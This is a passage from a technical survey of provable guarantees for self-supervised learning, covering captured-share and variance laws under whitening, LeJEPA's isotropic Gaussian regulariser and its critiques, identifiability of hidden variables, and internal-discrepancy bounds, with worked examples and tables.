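With a limited number of labels, errors in the estimated class averages add terms that depend on the global ratio. In the 2025 comparison of the two losses, these terms shrink like $V/m$. The 2026 paper restates the earlier bound with terms that shrink only like $1/\sqrt m$, and the faster rate cannot hold in general. For example, suppose the two class averages are 1 apart, and each class is Gaussian with no variance along the line through the averages and variance 1,000 in one perpendicular direction. With a million labels per class, the $V/m$ rate would bound the error at about 3%. The estimated averages are off by only about 0.03 in the wide direction, but this slightly tilts the boundary between the classes.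 Because a typical test input lies about 30 away from the line, the classifier gets about 25% of inputs wrong.

The sharper bound of 2026 replaces these terms with terms of order $V/m$ and $V^2/m$, so the number of labels must be large compared with $V^2$. Luthra and colleagues tested the new bound on pretrained encoders, using pairs of classes from mini-ImageNet. At moderate $m$, the new bound fell below 50%, the error of guessing, while the earlier bound stayed above 50%.

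They also trained SimCLR, VICReg, a masked autoencoder and DINOv2 on mini-ImageNet for 1,000 epochs. The directional ratio, measured for one class at a time, fell from 0.5–2 to 0.03–0.13. The global ratio fell only modestly, and in some runs rose for a time. All four methods therefore grouped the images by class only along the directions that separate the classes, and left large variance in other directions.

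The same geometry lets one encoder serve several tasks. Suppose two tasks are independent, such as classifying an object's shape and its colour. If both used the same direction, colour would vary within each shape class along that direction and make the directional ratio large. When the directional ratios are small, the two directions must therefore be nearly perpendicular. For two-class tasks with equal distances between the class averages, if the within-class variance along the line between the averages is 1% of the squared distance, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is at most 0.2. On artificial images with independent colour, background, shape and size, the cosines between tasks fell to nearly zero during training.

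### The captured share of a task

The variance ratios describe an encoder after training, but they do not explain why it keeps one task and loses another. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, address this for tasks with two equally common classes. Let the label $Y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The posterior score of a view is

$$\eta(x)=\mathbb E\,[Y\,|\,x].$$

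$\eta(x)$ is near $\pm1$ if the view reveals the class and 0 if the view contains no information about it. The captured share $B(f)$ is the mean square of the part of $\eta$ that a linear function of the centred representation can reproduce, which is also the share of the label's variance that the best linear regression on $f(x)$ explains. It lies between 0 and $\mathbb E\,[\eta(x)^2]$, and this upper limit is 1 if every view reveals its class. Multiplying the representation by an invertible matrix does not change $B$.

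The captured share $B$ can differ between encoders that have the same contrastive loss. In the example with two cats and two dogs, $B=1$ for the encoder with a perfect probe and $B=0$ for the encoder whose probe is at chance.

To find which tasks training keeps, Luthra and colleagues study the objective

$$\max_f\;\mathbb E\,[f(x)^\top f(x^+)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\,[f(x)]=0,\;\;\mathbb E\,[f(x)f(x)^\top]=I.$$

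The constraint, called whitening, makes the $d$ coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. Van Assel and colleagues solved the same problem for linear encoders, but here the encoder can be any function. The solution uses the eigenfunctions of the two-view operator, which are features whose eigenvalues measure their stability across views. Let $g_1,g_2,\dots$ be the nonconstant eigenfunctions, ordered from most to least stable, with eigenvalues $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$. The objective then equals $\sum_j\gamma_js_j$, where $s_j$ is the total squared weight that the coordinates of $f$ put on $g_j$. Whitening requires each $s_j$ to be between 0 and 1 and their sum to be $d$. The maximum therefore puts full weight on $g_1,\dots,g_d$ and none on the rest.

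An optimal encoder thus keeps the $d$ most stable eigenfunctions, up to rotation, and the captured share of any task is

$$B=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2,\qquad\beta_j=\mathbb E\,[\eta(x)\,g_j(x)].$$

A task survives to the extent that its posterior score consists of these $d$ features. The labels enter only through the $\beta_j$, after training.

This result requires $\gamma_d>\gamma_{d+1}$. The condition fails when views of different inputs never coincide, because the leading eigenvalues are then all 1, and encoders that attain the same optimal value can have any captured share between 0 and 1.

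Luthra and colleagues extend the result to two objectives closer to those used in practice. If a penalty on the covariance replaces the strict constraint, as in VICReg, the optimal encoder keeps the same features but gives the more stable ones a larger scale. Adding a linear predictor between the two views also leaves the selected features unchanged. This second objective is a simplified model of BYOL that keeps the whitening constraint and omits the slowly updated target network.

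### Smiling and hair colour

Luthra and colleagues illustrate the theory with a hypothetical encoder trained on photographs of faces whose colours change at random from view to view. The encoder might keep whether a person is smiling but lose their hair colour. A small model shows how this would happen.

Suppose each face has three independent two-valued properties: smiling or not, glasses or not, and dark or light hair. A view shows the smile correctly 97.4% of the time, the glasses 94.7% of the time, and the hair colour only 72.4% of the time, because recolouring often changes it. The correlation between the two views of a pair is then 0.9 for the smile, 0.8 for the glasses and 0.2 for the hair.

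With $d=2$, the optimal encoder keeps smiling and glasses, with captured shares of 0.9 and 0.8, and captures none of the hair colour. Combinations of properties are features too, and the third dimension encodes whether smiling and glasses are both present or both absent, because this feature has the next-largest eigenvalue, $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. Hair colour enters only at $d=4$, with a captured share of 0.2.

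The captured share depends on the task's labels, so computing it is not a guarantee in advance. A lower bound follows from the stability argument behind the spectral theorem:

$$B\;\ge\;\mathbb E\,[\eta(x)^2]-\frac{\mathbb E\,\big[(\eta(x)-\eta(x^+))^2\big]}{2(1-\gamma_{d+1})}.$$

In the model with $d=2$, this gives at least 0.58 for smiling, whose true value is 0.9, and a negative number for hair colour.

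### The exact variance law

For a whitened representation, the captured share fixes both variance ratios exactly:

$$\tilde V=\frac{1-B}{2B},\qquad V=\frac{d-B}{2B}.$$

Whitening sets the total variance in every direction to 1. Along the line between the class means, the difference between the means accounts for $B$ of this variance, so the variance within the classes averages $1-B$. In each of the other $d-1$ directions, the class means are equal, so the average variance within the classes is 1. The squared distance between the means is $4B$. Summing over the two classes gives the two formulas.

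For $B=0.9$ and $d=10$, the directional ratio is $0.1/1.8=0.056$ and the global ratio is $9.1/1.8=5.06$. Even at $B=1$, when the class is a linear function of the representation, the global ratio is $(d-1)/2$. Whitened encoders therefore never form clusters as tight as those of the supervised minimiser when $d$ is large, but a linear probe does not need tight clusters.

The nearest-mean classifier with $m$ labels per class has an expected error of at most

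$$1-B+\frac{d-B}{m}+\frac{1-B}{1-B+2mB}.$$

The first term, $2\tilde V/(1+2\tilde V)$, is Cantelli's bound for exactly known averages and is slightly less than the earlier bound of $2\tilde V$. The second term comes from estimating the averages in $d$ dimensions. The third bounds the chance that the estimated line between the averages points the wrong way. The table gives the bound for $B=0.9$.

| | $m=5$ | $m=50$ | $m=500$ |
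|---|---|---|---|
| $d=2$ | 0.331 | 0.123 | 0.102 |
| $d=10$ | 1.93 | 0.283 | 0.118 |
| $d=1{,}000$ | 200 | 20 | 2.1 |

With $d=10$, the bound on the error is 0.118 at 500 labels per class and vacuous at 5. It first falls below the error of guessing at 23. With the same variance ratios and 500 labels per class, the general bound of 2026 gives about 0.45 if the two classes have equal variance and no heavy tails. The new bound is tighter because it uses the whitening, but it is still far from the actual error in the face model, where a classifier that reads the smile directly from the view errs 2.6% of the time.

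More dimensions can only increase the captured share, but each one raises the number of labels the bound requires. An extra dimension tightens the bound only if it adds more than about $1/m$ to $B$.

### Tests on faces and artificial shapes

Luthra and colleagues tested the theory on CelebA, which has about 200,000 face photographs labelled with 40 binary attributes. They trained VICReg and the whitening-based method W-MSE from scratch, and also used three encoders pretrained on ImageNet. They kept the $d$ most stable directions of each representation and whitened them. The captured share differed widely between attributes. It approached 1 at moderate $d$ for the easiest ones, but the average over all 40 was lower. The trained encoders did better than randomly initialised ones over a wide range of $d$.

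The predicted directional ratio closely matched the ratio measured on separate images, over more than two orders of magnitude. This agreement shows that the estimates carry over from one set of images to another, but it is a weak test of the theory because the variance law is an algebraic identity for whitened data. The few-shot error fell as the captured share rose, and it was below the bound in every case.

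The table compares the bound with earlier bounds for the W-MSE encoder on the attribute "male or female". A value below 0.5 is better than guessing.

| Labels per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional bound, 2025 | 138 | 32 | 21 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Directional bound, 2026 | 1,544 | 283 | 127 | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| Captured share | 0.490 | 0.253 | 0.223 | 0.190 | 0.161 |

The comparison is tilted towards the new bound because Luthra and colleagues chose the best $d$ for each number of labels, while the older bounds used all dimensions of the representation without whitening. With one label per class, the new bound can be below 1 only at $d=1$, so a single direction must have captured about 81% of this attribute. The 2026 directional bound is worse than its predecessor up to 100 labels, because its $V^2/m$ term dominates when the global ratio is large.

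If several tasks are nearly uncorrelated and well captured, the average representations of the groups they define form a box whose side lengths are proportional to the square roots of the captured shares. In the face model with $d=2$, the averages for the four combinations of smiling and glasses are at $(\pm0.95,\,\pm0.89)$. Across 1,646 triples of CelebA attributes, group averages were closer to the predicted box when the captured shares were higher.

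The central claim, that training keeps the most stable features, has less support. Luthra and colleagues computed the captured share of each attribute from an encoder's full representation, and again from only its most stable directions, which they found without labels. The median difference was below 0.05 for the ImageNet encoders, which shows that the stable part of a representation contains most of its information about the attributes. But because they looked for stable directions only within the learned representation, the test cannot show whether the photographs have more stable features that the encoder failed to learn. For the VICReg encoder trained on CelebA, the selection kept 2,046 of 2,048 directions, so the two results were almost certain to agree.

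The experiments on dSprites and 3DShapes, two sets of computer-generated shapes with known properties, gave the same relations between captured share, variance and group averages. But the two views used to find the stable directions were identical copies of the image, so every feature was perfectly stable across them. The results therefore support the geometry but do not test whether stability determines which tasks the representation keeps.

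## Predicting one embedding from another: an objective derived from a guarantee

Luthra and colleagues assume a whitened representation and work out which tasks it keeps the information for. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) instead assume that the tasks are unknown in advance, derive the distribution of embeddings that suits such tasks best, and turn it into a training loss.

### Joint-embedding predictive architectures

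A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting the embedding of one part of an input from the embedding of another, such as two regions of a photograph or two moments of a video. With a predictor $q$, the usual loss, in the form that *Social-JEPA* (2026) gives, is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{JEPA}}=\mathbb E\,\|q(z)-\mathrm{sg}(z^+)\|^2,$$

where the stop-gradient sg means that training treats $z^+$ as a fixed target. The network never has to reproduce pixels, which helps when irrelevant variation is strong, as Van Assel and colleagues showed. But a constant embedding is perfectly predictable. The loss also leaves the shape of the embeddings open. At zero loss, any invertible linear change of the embeddings is equally good if the predictor changes to match.

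Engineers usually prevent collapse with heuristics such as stop-gradients, slowly updated teacher networks (as in BYOL), whitening layers or negative pairs. Balestriero and LeCun argue that these heuristics need careful tuning and lack guarantees, and that degenerate embeddings can still minimise some of the criteria. Their method, LeJEPA, uses no predictor, teacher or stop-gradient.

### The best distribution for an unknown task

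Balestriero and LeCun first consider a linear probe with a ridge penalty $\mu$ on its weights. Along a direction in which the embeddings have variance $v$, the penalty shrinks the probe's weight by a fraction $\mu/(v+\mu)$. With $\mu=1$, variances of 1.8 and 0.2 give shrinkage of 36% and 83%, while two variances of 1 give 50% in both directions. For a fixed total variance, the largest shrinkage is smallest when the variances are equal.

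Without a penalty on the probe, rescaling a coordinate rescales its weight by the inverse factor, so the predictions stay the same. Unequal variances do make the weights noisier, but since the predictions don't change, this is a weak argument for equal variances.

The main theorem concerns a nearest-neighbour probe, which predicts the label at a point $z$ by averaging the labels of all examples within a radius $r$. Let $p$ be the density of the embeddings and $\eta(z)$ the probability of the class given the embedding. For small $r$, the bias of the prediction is

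$$\text{bias}(z)\approx\frac{r^2}{d+2}\Big(\nabla\eta(z)^\top\nabla\log p(z)+\tfrac12\Delta\eta(z)\Big).$$

The first term arises because more neighbours lie on the denser side of $z$, which shifts the average towards the labels there. The second comes from the curvature of $\eta$ and would exist under any density.

Balestriero and LeCun express "unknown task" as an assumption about the slopes of $\eta$: they average to zero, are equally large in every direction, and have the same typical size $\tau$ everywhere. If the slopes are also unrelated to the curvature, the average squared bias is

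$$\frac{r^4}{(d+2)^2}\big(\tau^2J(p)+\text{const}\big),\qquad J(p)=\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\log p(z)\|^2.$$

$J(p)$ is the Fisher information of the density. By the Cramér–Rao bound, a density with covariance $\Sigma$ has $J(p)\ge\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1})$, with equality only for a Gaussian. If the variances add up to $t$, then $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1})\ge d^2/t$, with equality only when the variance is the same in every direction. The isotropic Gaussian is therefore the unique minimiser for a given $t$.

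For $d=2$ and $t=2$, the isotropic Gaussian has $J=2$. A Gaussian with variances 1.8 and 0.2 has $J=5.6$. Two independent logistic coordinates with equal variances, which have slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian, have $J=2.2$. In this example, making the variances unequal raises $J$ far more than changing the Gaussian shape does.

The theorem concerns bias, not classification error. For kernel regression, a smoother version of the same probe, the isotropic Gaussian minimises only an upper bound on the worst-case bias.

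### Turning the theorem into a regulariser

Comparing distributions in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so Balestriero and LeCun compare one-dimensional projections. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions are equal exactly when their projections onto every line are equal. Their regulariser is called SIGReg, for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation. For a batch of $n$ embeddings it is

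$$\text{SIGReg}=\frac1M\sum_{a}\;n\int\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\mathrm i\,t\,a^\top z_i}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2w(t)\,dt.$$

Each training step draws $M$ new random directions $a$, typically 1,024, and projects every embedding onto each of them. The inner average is the characteristic function of the projected values, which determines their distribution. For a standard Gaussian, it equals $e^{-t^2/2}$. The integral adds up the squared differences between the two, with a weight $w(t)=e^{-t^2/2}$ that favours small $t$. This is the 1983 Epps–Pulley test for normality. In practice, 17 values of $t$ between $-5$ and 5 are enough to approximate the integral.

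SIGReg is about 105 when all 256 embeddings in a batch are zero, and averages about 1.06 for 256 Gaussian samples. It also detects failures that a covariance penalty such as VICReg's misses. Suppose the first coordinate is Gaussian and the second is the same number with a random sign. The two are uncorrelated with variance 1, but all points lie on two diagonal lines. If we project the points onto either diagonal, half of them land exactly at zero, so the projected distribution is far from Gaussian.

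The full loss for a set of views is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{LeJEPA}}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E\,\|z-\bar z\|^2+\lambda\,\text{SIGReg},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average embedding of the input's large crops, and every view, including small crops, must match it. The recommended $\lambda$ is 0.05.

### Accuracy, stability and the training loss

Balestriero and LeCun report 79% linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet for a Huge Vision Transformer. They also trained about 50 architectures from eight families on a ten-class subset, and all reached between 91.5% and 95%. On the full dataset, a Large Vision Transformer reached 72.2% with batches of 128 and 74.7% with batches of 512.

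The number of large crops mattered more. With four views per image, accuracy was 72.3% with two large crops and 53.1% with one. As with the spectral contrastive loss, the theorem covers the vector that the loss acts on, but the probe uses the representation before the projector.

The training loss also tracked probe accuracy well across runs with different settings, with a rank correlation of about 85%. The correlation rose to nearly 99% when Balestriero and LeCun divided the loss by $\lambda^{0.4}$. This would let engineers choose between runs without labels, although finding the exponent 0.4 required labels. For masked autoencoders, loss and accuracy were only weakly related.

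The correlation covers only encoders produced by ordinary training, so it does not contradict the shuffling argument of Saunshi and colleagues. That argument also applies to LeJEPA's loss when views of different inputs do not overlap.

### Trained embeddings are not isotropic

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that SIGReg enforces its target only weakly. They searched for batches of 256 embeddings that lie in a lower-dimensional subspace but have a low SIGReg value. With $d=64$, batches confined to 48 dimensions scored lower than every real Gaussian batch, and the test accepted 90% of batches confined to 32 dimensions.

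The cause is sampling noise. When Gaussian embeddings are confined to 48 of 64 dimensions, their variance differs between random directions, and these differences have a variance of 0.010. Estimating from a batch of 256 adds about $2/256=0.008$ through sampling error. Using more directions does not reduce this error, but a batch of 1,024 reduces it to 0.002, and the test then rejects the collapsed batches.

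The alignment term also works against the Gaussian target. If all views of an image have embeddings of the same length, the image's alignment loss is its squared length times the disagreement between the directions of its views. Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and one must have length 1 and the other length 2. The total alignment loss is $4\times0.1+1\times0.4=0.8$ if the second image has the shorter length, and 1.7 if the first does. Training therefore gives ambiguous images short embeddings, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian the length is independent of the direction.

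Das and Chaudhari built PolarReg, a regulariser that matches lengths and angles separately and lets the length depend on the direction. In an early version, adding a penalty to make the two independent lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 81.0% to 80.0%, compared with 78.9% for SIGReg. The table gives the ImageNet linear-probe accuracies they list. iBOT, like DINO, is a self-distillation method, and I-JEPA is a JEPA with a teacher network.

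| Method | Vision Transformer | Epochs | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | Large | 100 | 75.6 |
| PolarReg | Large | 100 | 77.2 |
| PolarReg | Large | 400 | 78.8 |
| DINO | Base | 400 | 78.2 |
| iBOT | Base | 400 | 79.8 |
| I-JEPA | Huge | 300 | 79.3 |

iBOT has the highest accuracy despite its smaller network. Deriving the objective from a theorem has made training simpler, but it has not yet made the encoder better than the ones that rely on heuristics.

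### What "unknown task" assumes

The theorem treats every direction of the embedding space as equally likely to matter. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (Santoso, Fadil and colleagues, 2026) shows the drawback when a task does favour a direction, using a ridge probe with $\mu=1$ on two coordinates. Moving the variances from (1.8, 0.2) to (1.2, 0.8) raises the error from 0.13 to 0.21 for a task that depends only on the first coordinate. It also lowers the worst-case error, which occurs when the task depends only on the second coordinate, from 0.69 to 0.31.

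Any knowledge about the tasks therefore changes the best target distribution. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) describes the structure of the downstream tasks with a matrix $H$ and finds that the best worst-case covariance is proportional to $H^{-1}$. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) repeats LeJEPA's derivation for data with two modalities and finds a different target distribution when the tasks couple them.

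The assumption of a smooth density on flat space also matters. If embeddings are spread uniformly over a sphere, no side of a point is denser than another, so the first term of the bias vanishes. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) lists several 2026 papers that choose other targets, including the uniform distribution on the sphere, and notes that they all fall outside the setting in which LeJEPA's theorem holds.

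### Shape without content

A more basic limit is that the bias is measured against $\eta(z)$, the best prediction possible from the embedding. If the embedding contains no information about the class, $\eta$ is constant and the bias is zero, but the probe does no better than guessing.

Santoso and colleagues turn this into a counterexample. Each view contains the class, its own noise, and a random Gaussian vector shared by both views but unrelated to the class. An encoder that outputs only this vector gives both views the same embedding, and its embeddings have an exactly isotropic Gaussian distribution. It therefore minimises LeJEPA's population loss, but its output has no information about the class, even though the class can be recovered from every view.

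They found a similar failure in text. One encoder learned to match the embeddings of corrupted and clean sentences, and another learned to predict the clean characters. Both had a regulariser with a Gaussian target, and their embeddings had nearly equal rank. When the text was heavily corrupted, a readout recovered 13.5% of the characters from the first encoder's embeddings and 98.8% from the second's. The two training recipes differed in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate a single cause, but it does show that a healthy-looking embedding distribution is weak evidence that the embeddings contain useful information.

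### Recovering the hidden variables

A second kind of guarantee directly concerns content. The assumption is that hidden variables $s$, such as an object's position and colour, produce each input through an unknown function, $x=g(s)$. The guarantee is that $f(x)$ equals $s$ up to a simple transformation.

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma et al., 2021) proved the first result of this kind for InfoNCE. It assumes that the hidden variables are uniformly distributed on a sphere, that $g$ never maps two of them to the same input, and that a positive pair has a density proportional to $e^{\kappa s^\top s^+}$, so nearby values are more likely to be paired. With unlimited negatives, every differentiable encoder that minimises the loss recovers $s$ up to a rotation or reflection and a scale factor.

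The proof has three steps. With unlimited negatives, InfoNCE becomes a cross-entropy between the true distribution of $s^+$ given $s$ and the one that the encoder implies. At the minimum, the two distributions agree, so $f(x)^\top f(x^+)$ must be proportional to $s^\top s^+$. A map of the sphere that preserves all inner products up to scale must be a rotation or reflection, followed by scaling.

A linear probe then succeeds on any task that is linear in $s$. The result fails if the views leave a hidden variable fixed, as in the study by Zaliaduonis and colleagues.

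Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved a counterpart for LeJEPA in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026). They assume that the hidden variables $s$ are independent standard Gaussians and that the second view's hidden variables are $s^+=\rho s+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise. If the encoder has as many output dimensions as there are hidden variables, every minimiser of the LeJEPA objective outputs $s$ up to a rotation or reflection.

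This follows from the eigenfunctions of the two-view operator. A linear feature of $s$ has a correlation of $\rho$ between views, a quadratic one $\rho^2$ and a cubic one $\rho^3$. At $\rho=0.9$ the quadratic correlation is 0.81, so any nonlinear distortion makes the views agree less. The proof uses only the whitening that the Gaussian target implies, so VICReg's constraint would also work. The Gaussian shape alone cannot identify the variables. Rotating each point of a two-dimensional Gaussian by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre distorts the variables into a spiral but leaves the distribution exactly Gaussian.

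The theorem also excludes the encoder of Santoso and colleagues, because an encoder with one dimension for every hidden variable cannot leave any out. When Klindt and colleagues gave an encoder fewer dimensions than the eight hidden variables in their data, it kept some variables and lost the rest. This agrees with Luthra and colleagues' account of which tasks a short representation keeps.

On simulated data, LeJEPA recovered up to 2,048 hidden variables almost perfectly, with $R^2$ above 0.999. For a simulated two-joint robot arm, $R^2$ was 0.95 when the joint angles followed the Gaussian model, but it never exceeded 0.5 when a trained controller moved the arm. Klindt and colleagues proved that among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and the same distribution in both views, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery, so such failures are to be expected. *Beyond Gaussian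 Worlds* (2026) shows that this uniqueness does not extend to hidden variables such as angles and directions, where the target distribution should match the geometry of the variables.

### Random signals and private noise

In Klindt and colleagues' model, every hidden variable is worth recovering, but real observations also contain nuisance, such as sensor noise. In September, Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) proved in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance* that training can tell the signal from the nuisance. This is not obvious, because the signal itself may change at random, which makes both partly unpredictable.

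Their observation is $x=g(s,u)$, where $s$ is the signal and $u$ the nuisance. The context $c$, for example the previous video frames, helps to predict $s$. The nuisance is private, meaning that once $s$ is known, $u$ carries no information about $c$. A drifting ball fits this description: its drift is random, but its position is related to where it was before, while camera noise is unrelated to earlier frames. The objective is to maximise

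$$-\frac1{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\,\|z-q(z_c)\|^2+H(z),$$

where $z_c$ is the embedding of the context and the entropy $H(z)$ measures how spread out the embeddings are. Mikulasch and Zenke show that this objective rewards two things at once, keeping the information that the embedding shares with the context and matching the learned Gaussian predictor.

Assume that $s$ given $c$ is Gaussian with a fixed covariance, that the predicted means vary in every direction, and that training reaches the ideal optimum. Then $d$ is at least the number of signal variables, and

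$$s=Az+b$$

for some matrix $A$ and vector $b$.

To see why in one dimension, suppose that $s$ is Gaussian with variance 1, and has mean $-1$ in context $c_0$ and $1$ in context $c_1$. The log-ratio of its two densities is $2s$, because the squares cancel. This ratio contains all the evidence that the observation gives about which of the two contexts occurred. At the optimum $z$ keeps that evidence, so the log-ratio for $z$ must also equal $2s$. The learned model is also Gaussian with a fixed variance, so its log-ratio is a linear function of $z$ plus a constant, and therefore so is $s$.

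The hidden variables must be Gaussian given the context, but their overall distribution need not be. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, had already shown that the overall distribution can be left unconstrained when there is no nuisance. Recovery therefore doesn't depend on LeJEPA's isotropic target. The hidden variables are recovered only up to a linear map, while *DSReg* (2026) aims for a stronger result, recovering each one separately.

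Under the theorem, the encoder need not discard the nuisance variables. If $d$ exceeds the number of signal variables, the extra dimensions may encode the nuisance, though a linear probe can ignore those dimensions. Success also depends on how the entropy is estimated during training. In simulations with 20 signal and 15 nuisance variables, $R^2$ was 0.98 with a covariance-based estimate close to VICReg and 0.44 with a kernel estimate related to SimCLR.

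In a test with a simulated hopping robot whose colours and background changed at random, a linear probe could recover the robot's state from the embeddings. When Mikulasch and Zenke added a decoder trained to reconstruct the image, the embeddings encoded some of this random variation and the probe could no longer recover the state.

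## What the results share and where they differ

The guarantees rest on different assumptions about the views and the encoder, and they do not all bound the same quantity. The table compares the main results.

| Result | Objective | Assumption on the views | Restriction on the encoder | Quantity bounded | Computed on real data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Contrastive | Independent given the class | None | Loss of the mean classifier | Yes, on CIFAR-10 |
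| Zhang and colleagues (overlap) | InfoNCE | Shared views link the inputs of a class | Keeps positive pairs within $\varepsilon$ | Loss of the mean classifier | No, only a proxy for overlap |
| Huang and colleagues | InfoNCE or cross-correlation | Most inputs of a class have nearby views | Smooth, with separated class centres | Error of the nearest-centre classifier | No, only the closeness of views |
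| HaoChen and colleagues | Spectral contrastive | Few weakly connected groups | Can represent a minimiser | Linear-probe error | No |
| Saunshi and colleagues | Spectral contrastive | None on overlap | Linear in fixed features | Linear-probe error | No |
| HaoChen and Ma | Variant of the spectral loss | Pairs rarely leave their group | Cannot split a group | Squared error of the probe | No, only a surrogate |
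| Lee and colleagues | Predicting the hidden part | Parts independent given the class and a latent variable | Representation is the prediction | Excess risk of the probe | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (masking) | Reconstruction plus uniformity | Inputs of a class share hidden parts | Bi-Lipschitz decoder | Error of the mean classifier | Two terms only |
| Van Assel and colleagues | Joint embedding and reconstruction | Alterations disturb the noise enough | Linear, with $d$ equal to the signal's dimension | Convergence to the noise-free encoder | Not an error bound |
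| Luthra and colleagues | Agreement under whitening | None for the error bound | Whitened | Few-shot error on two classes | Yes, on CelebA |
| Klindt and colleagues | LeJEPA | Gaussian hidden variables | $d$ equal to their number | Recovery up to rotation or reflection | Not an error bound |
| Mikulasch and Zenke | Prediction plus entropy | Gaussian signal given the context, private noise | $d$ at least the signal's dimension | Recovery up to a linear map | Not an error bound |

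Arora and colleagues' bound is vacuous at the values of $K$ that engineers use. Luthra and colleagues' bound guarantees better accuracy than guessing on some face attributes, but computing it requires the task's labels. The overlap bounds depend on properties of the whole population of views, which we can't measure directly from a finite set of photographs.

### The common core

Several of these objectives learn the same features when data are unlimited and the encoder can compute any function. The spectral contrastive loss and agreement under whitening both keep the $d$ most stable eigenfunctions of the two-view operator, and a VICReg-style covariance penalty keeps the same features at different scales. *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* calls this view standard and the differences among losses largely cosmetic. *Contextures* (2025) extends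 this view to supervised learning and to manifold learning, which looks for low-dimensional structure in data. In its framework, each method recovers the leading singular functions of an operator that links inputs to a "context", such as a label or an altered view.

The two-view operator contains no labels, so every guarantee needs a separate premise that connects its eigenfunctions to the task. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) shows where this premise comes from by comparing self-supervised learning with canonical correlation analysis. In canonical correlation analysis, both views come with the problem, for example the sound of speech and the movements of the mouth. In self-supervised learning, the engineer makes the views by altering an input, and whatever the alterations preserve becomes the common factor. The premise is therefore a claim about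 the engineer's choice of alterations. HaoChen and colleagues express it as a small probability $\alpha$ of misreading the class from a view, and Van Assel and colleagues as a division of the input space into signal and noise.

### Objectives outside the core

InfoNCE in its usual form does not fit exactly. Its ideal similarity is the logarithm of $\Pr(x,x')/(\Pr(x)\Pr(x'))$, but embeddings of length one cannot always reproduce it. Suppose that a view $u$ has probability 0.9 and a view $w$ has probability 0.1, and that positive pairs are $(u,u)$ with probability 0.85, $(w,w)$ with probability 0.05, and mixed with probability 0.05 in each order. The ratio is then 1.05 for $u$ with itself and 5 for $w$ with itself. Unit length forces both self-similarities to be equal, so no encoder can match both ratios. The temperature also limits the fit. At $\tau=0.5$, $e^{z^\top z'/\tau}$ varies by a factor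 of at most $e^4\approx55$, but views that never form a positive pair have a ratio of zero, and matching that would require an infinite factor.

Using pixels as targets changes the operator. In one case in *Contextures*, the operator includes the inner products between inputs, so it depends on pixel values as well as on the views. For reconstruction with a linear decoder, the best representation consists of the main directions in which the average input given the view varies across views.

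The example of two cats and two dogs under strong alterations shows the effect. Let one pixel be 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and let another be $s$ for the first cat, $-s$ for the second and 0 for the dogs. The best prediction of the class pixel from a view is 0.92 times its typical value, so the prediction's variance is 0.846. For the other pixel, the factor is 0.24 and the variance is $0.029\,s^2$. If only one feature can be kept, reconstruction keeps the class when $s$ is below about 5.4 and otherwise keeps the difference between the two cats. Whitened joint embedding keeps the class for any $s$.

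Self-distillation fits even less well, because it has no population minimiser for a theorem to describe.

### Internal discrepancy

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, look for a common element in the premises instead of the objectives. For each view $x$, they compare the average representation of its positives with the average representation $\mu_y$ of its class:

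$$\mathrm{Disc}(f)=\mathbb E_x\,\Big\|\,\mathbb E\,[f(x^+)\,|\,x]-\mu_{y(x)}\Big\|.$$

Their theorem adds this distance to the contrastive loss. For every encoder,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}(f)\le\mathcal L_{\text{con}}(f)+\eta\,\mathrm{Disc}(f).$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}$ is the contrastive loss with class means in place of the positive and the negatives, and $\eta$ limits how fast the loss changes with the positive's representation. For InfoNCE at temperature 1 with unit-length representations, $\eta=1$. The proof adds one step to that of Arora and colleagues. This step replaces the average positive with the class mean, which changes the loss by at most $\eta$ times the distance between them.

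Wang and colleagues show how seven earlier assumptions limit the discrepancy. The table gives four of them for representations of length one.

| Earlier assumption | Limit on $\mathrm{Disc}(f)$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Views independent given the class | 0 | 0 |
| A share $\sigma$ of each class has views within $\delta$ | $\sigma^2(L\delta+2\varepsilon)+2(1-\sigma^2)$ | 0.46 for $\sigma=0.9$, $\delta=0$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
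| The network cannot split a class cleanly | $a_1+a_2/\sqrt\beta$ | 0.30 for $a_1=a_2=0.1$, $\beta=0.25$ |
| Positive pairs differ in label with probability $\alpha$ | within-class spread $+\,2\alpha$ | 0.32 for spread 0.3, $\alpha=0.01$ |

In the second row, $L$ limits how fast the encoder's output changes with its input. In the third, $a_1$ is the average distance between positive pairs and $a_2$ is the root mean square of that distance. With ten balanced classes and many negatives, the best encoder's loss is only 0.92 below that of guessing, so a discrepancy of 0.46 is half of that difference. The seven assumptions do not include the conductance condition of HaoChen and colleagues.

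The new term separates encoders that the contrastive loss cannot. Of the two encoders that place two cats and two dogs on a circle, the one with a perfect probe has a discrepancy of 0.71, and the one whose probe is at chance has a discrepancy of 1. But with one negative, the bounds are 1.07 and 1.36, and both are vacuous because a classifier with no information has a loss of 0.69.

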